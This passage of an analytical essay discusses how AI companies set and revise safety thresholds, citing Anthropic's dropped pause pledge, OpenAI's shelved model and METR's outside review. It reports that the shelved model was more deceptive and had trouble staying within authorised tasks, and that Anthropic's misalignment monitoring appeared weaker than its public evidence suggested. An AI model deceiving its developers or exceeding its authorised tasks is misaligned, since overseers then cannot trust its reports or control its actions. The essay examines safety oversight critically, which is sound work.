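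Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In its original policy, it had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures, whatever other companies did. The new policy replaced that promise with regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR replied in the same article that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company," citing the decision.

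Kaplan's argument may be right, because a pause by one careful company could hand the lead to a careless one. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to stop regardless of what they do is worth little if their progress is reason enough to drop it. Anthropic did delay training its next model in November 2026, so a company without a fixed rule can still choose caution, though nobody could have held Anthropic to that choice.

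In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays The Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Of the three cases, this one best supports the view that companies act on bad results, since OpenAI gave up a planned release. However, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as failure. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. An outsider would need both models' results on the same tests, with the same pass mark, to know whether the new model was safer or the standard was lower.

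### Fixed thresholds or flexible ones?

People who set thresholds early are guessing which abilities will be dangerous and which tests will detect them. Those guesses can be badly wrong. The organisers of the 2023 crux questions expected short-term economic growth to matter, but the median participant in both groups said it would make no difference. A company bound to a poor measure might delay a harmless model and release a dangerous one that passed.

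A flexible threshold lets a company correct such mistakes, but it also lets the company excuse itself. In May 2025 Anthropic took the cautious course of applying stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make weapons. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but because the change came just before the standard took effect, it is hard to tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or excusing itself.

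Whether companies tighten or loosen their rules gives outsiders some evidence of why they changed them. If companies revise their rules only because they have learned more, some revisions should make the rules stricter. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, so not every change has loosened the rules. Repeated loosening would be suspicious but not conclusive, since the first rules may have been too strict.

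A company could keep most of the benefits of both approaches by fixing the procedure for changing a threshold. It would publish the test and the pass mark before training a model, apply any revision only to the next model, and report results under both the old rule and the new one. The company could still revise its thresholds as it learned, but it could not use a new rule to pass a model that had failed the old one. It might have to break the procedure in an emergency, but everyone would see that it had done so.

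Outside assessors can check whether a company is interpreting its own results fairly. CASP went further with its blind scoring, while AI companies mostly choose their own tests. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so the claim would lose its main support as the models improved. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

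Published forecasts add a date and a number that nobody can change unnoticed. If forecasters had given a 70% chance that a company's next model would cross a threshold, and the company then removed that threshold, readers could see that the change was convenient for the company. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast four of the institute's most informative questions and to say how each answer would change the risk of extinction. Such forecasts are less useful as early warnings. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved the first in September. A company that had waited for forecasters to expect a breakthrough before preparing its protections would have started too late.
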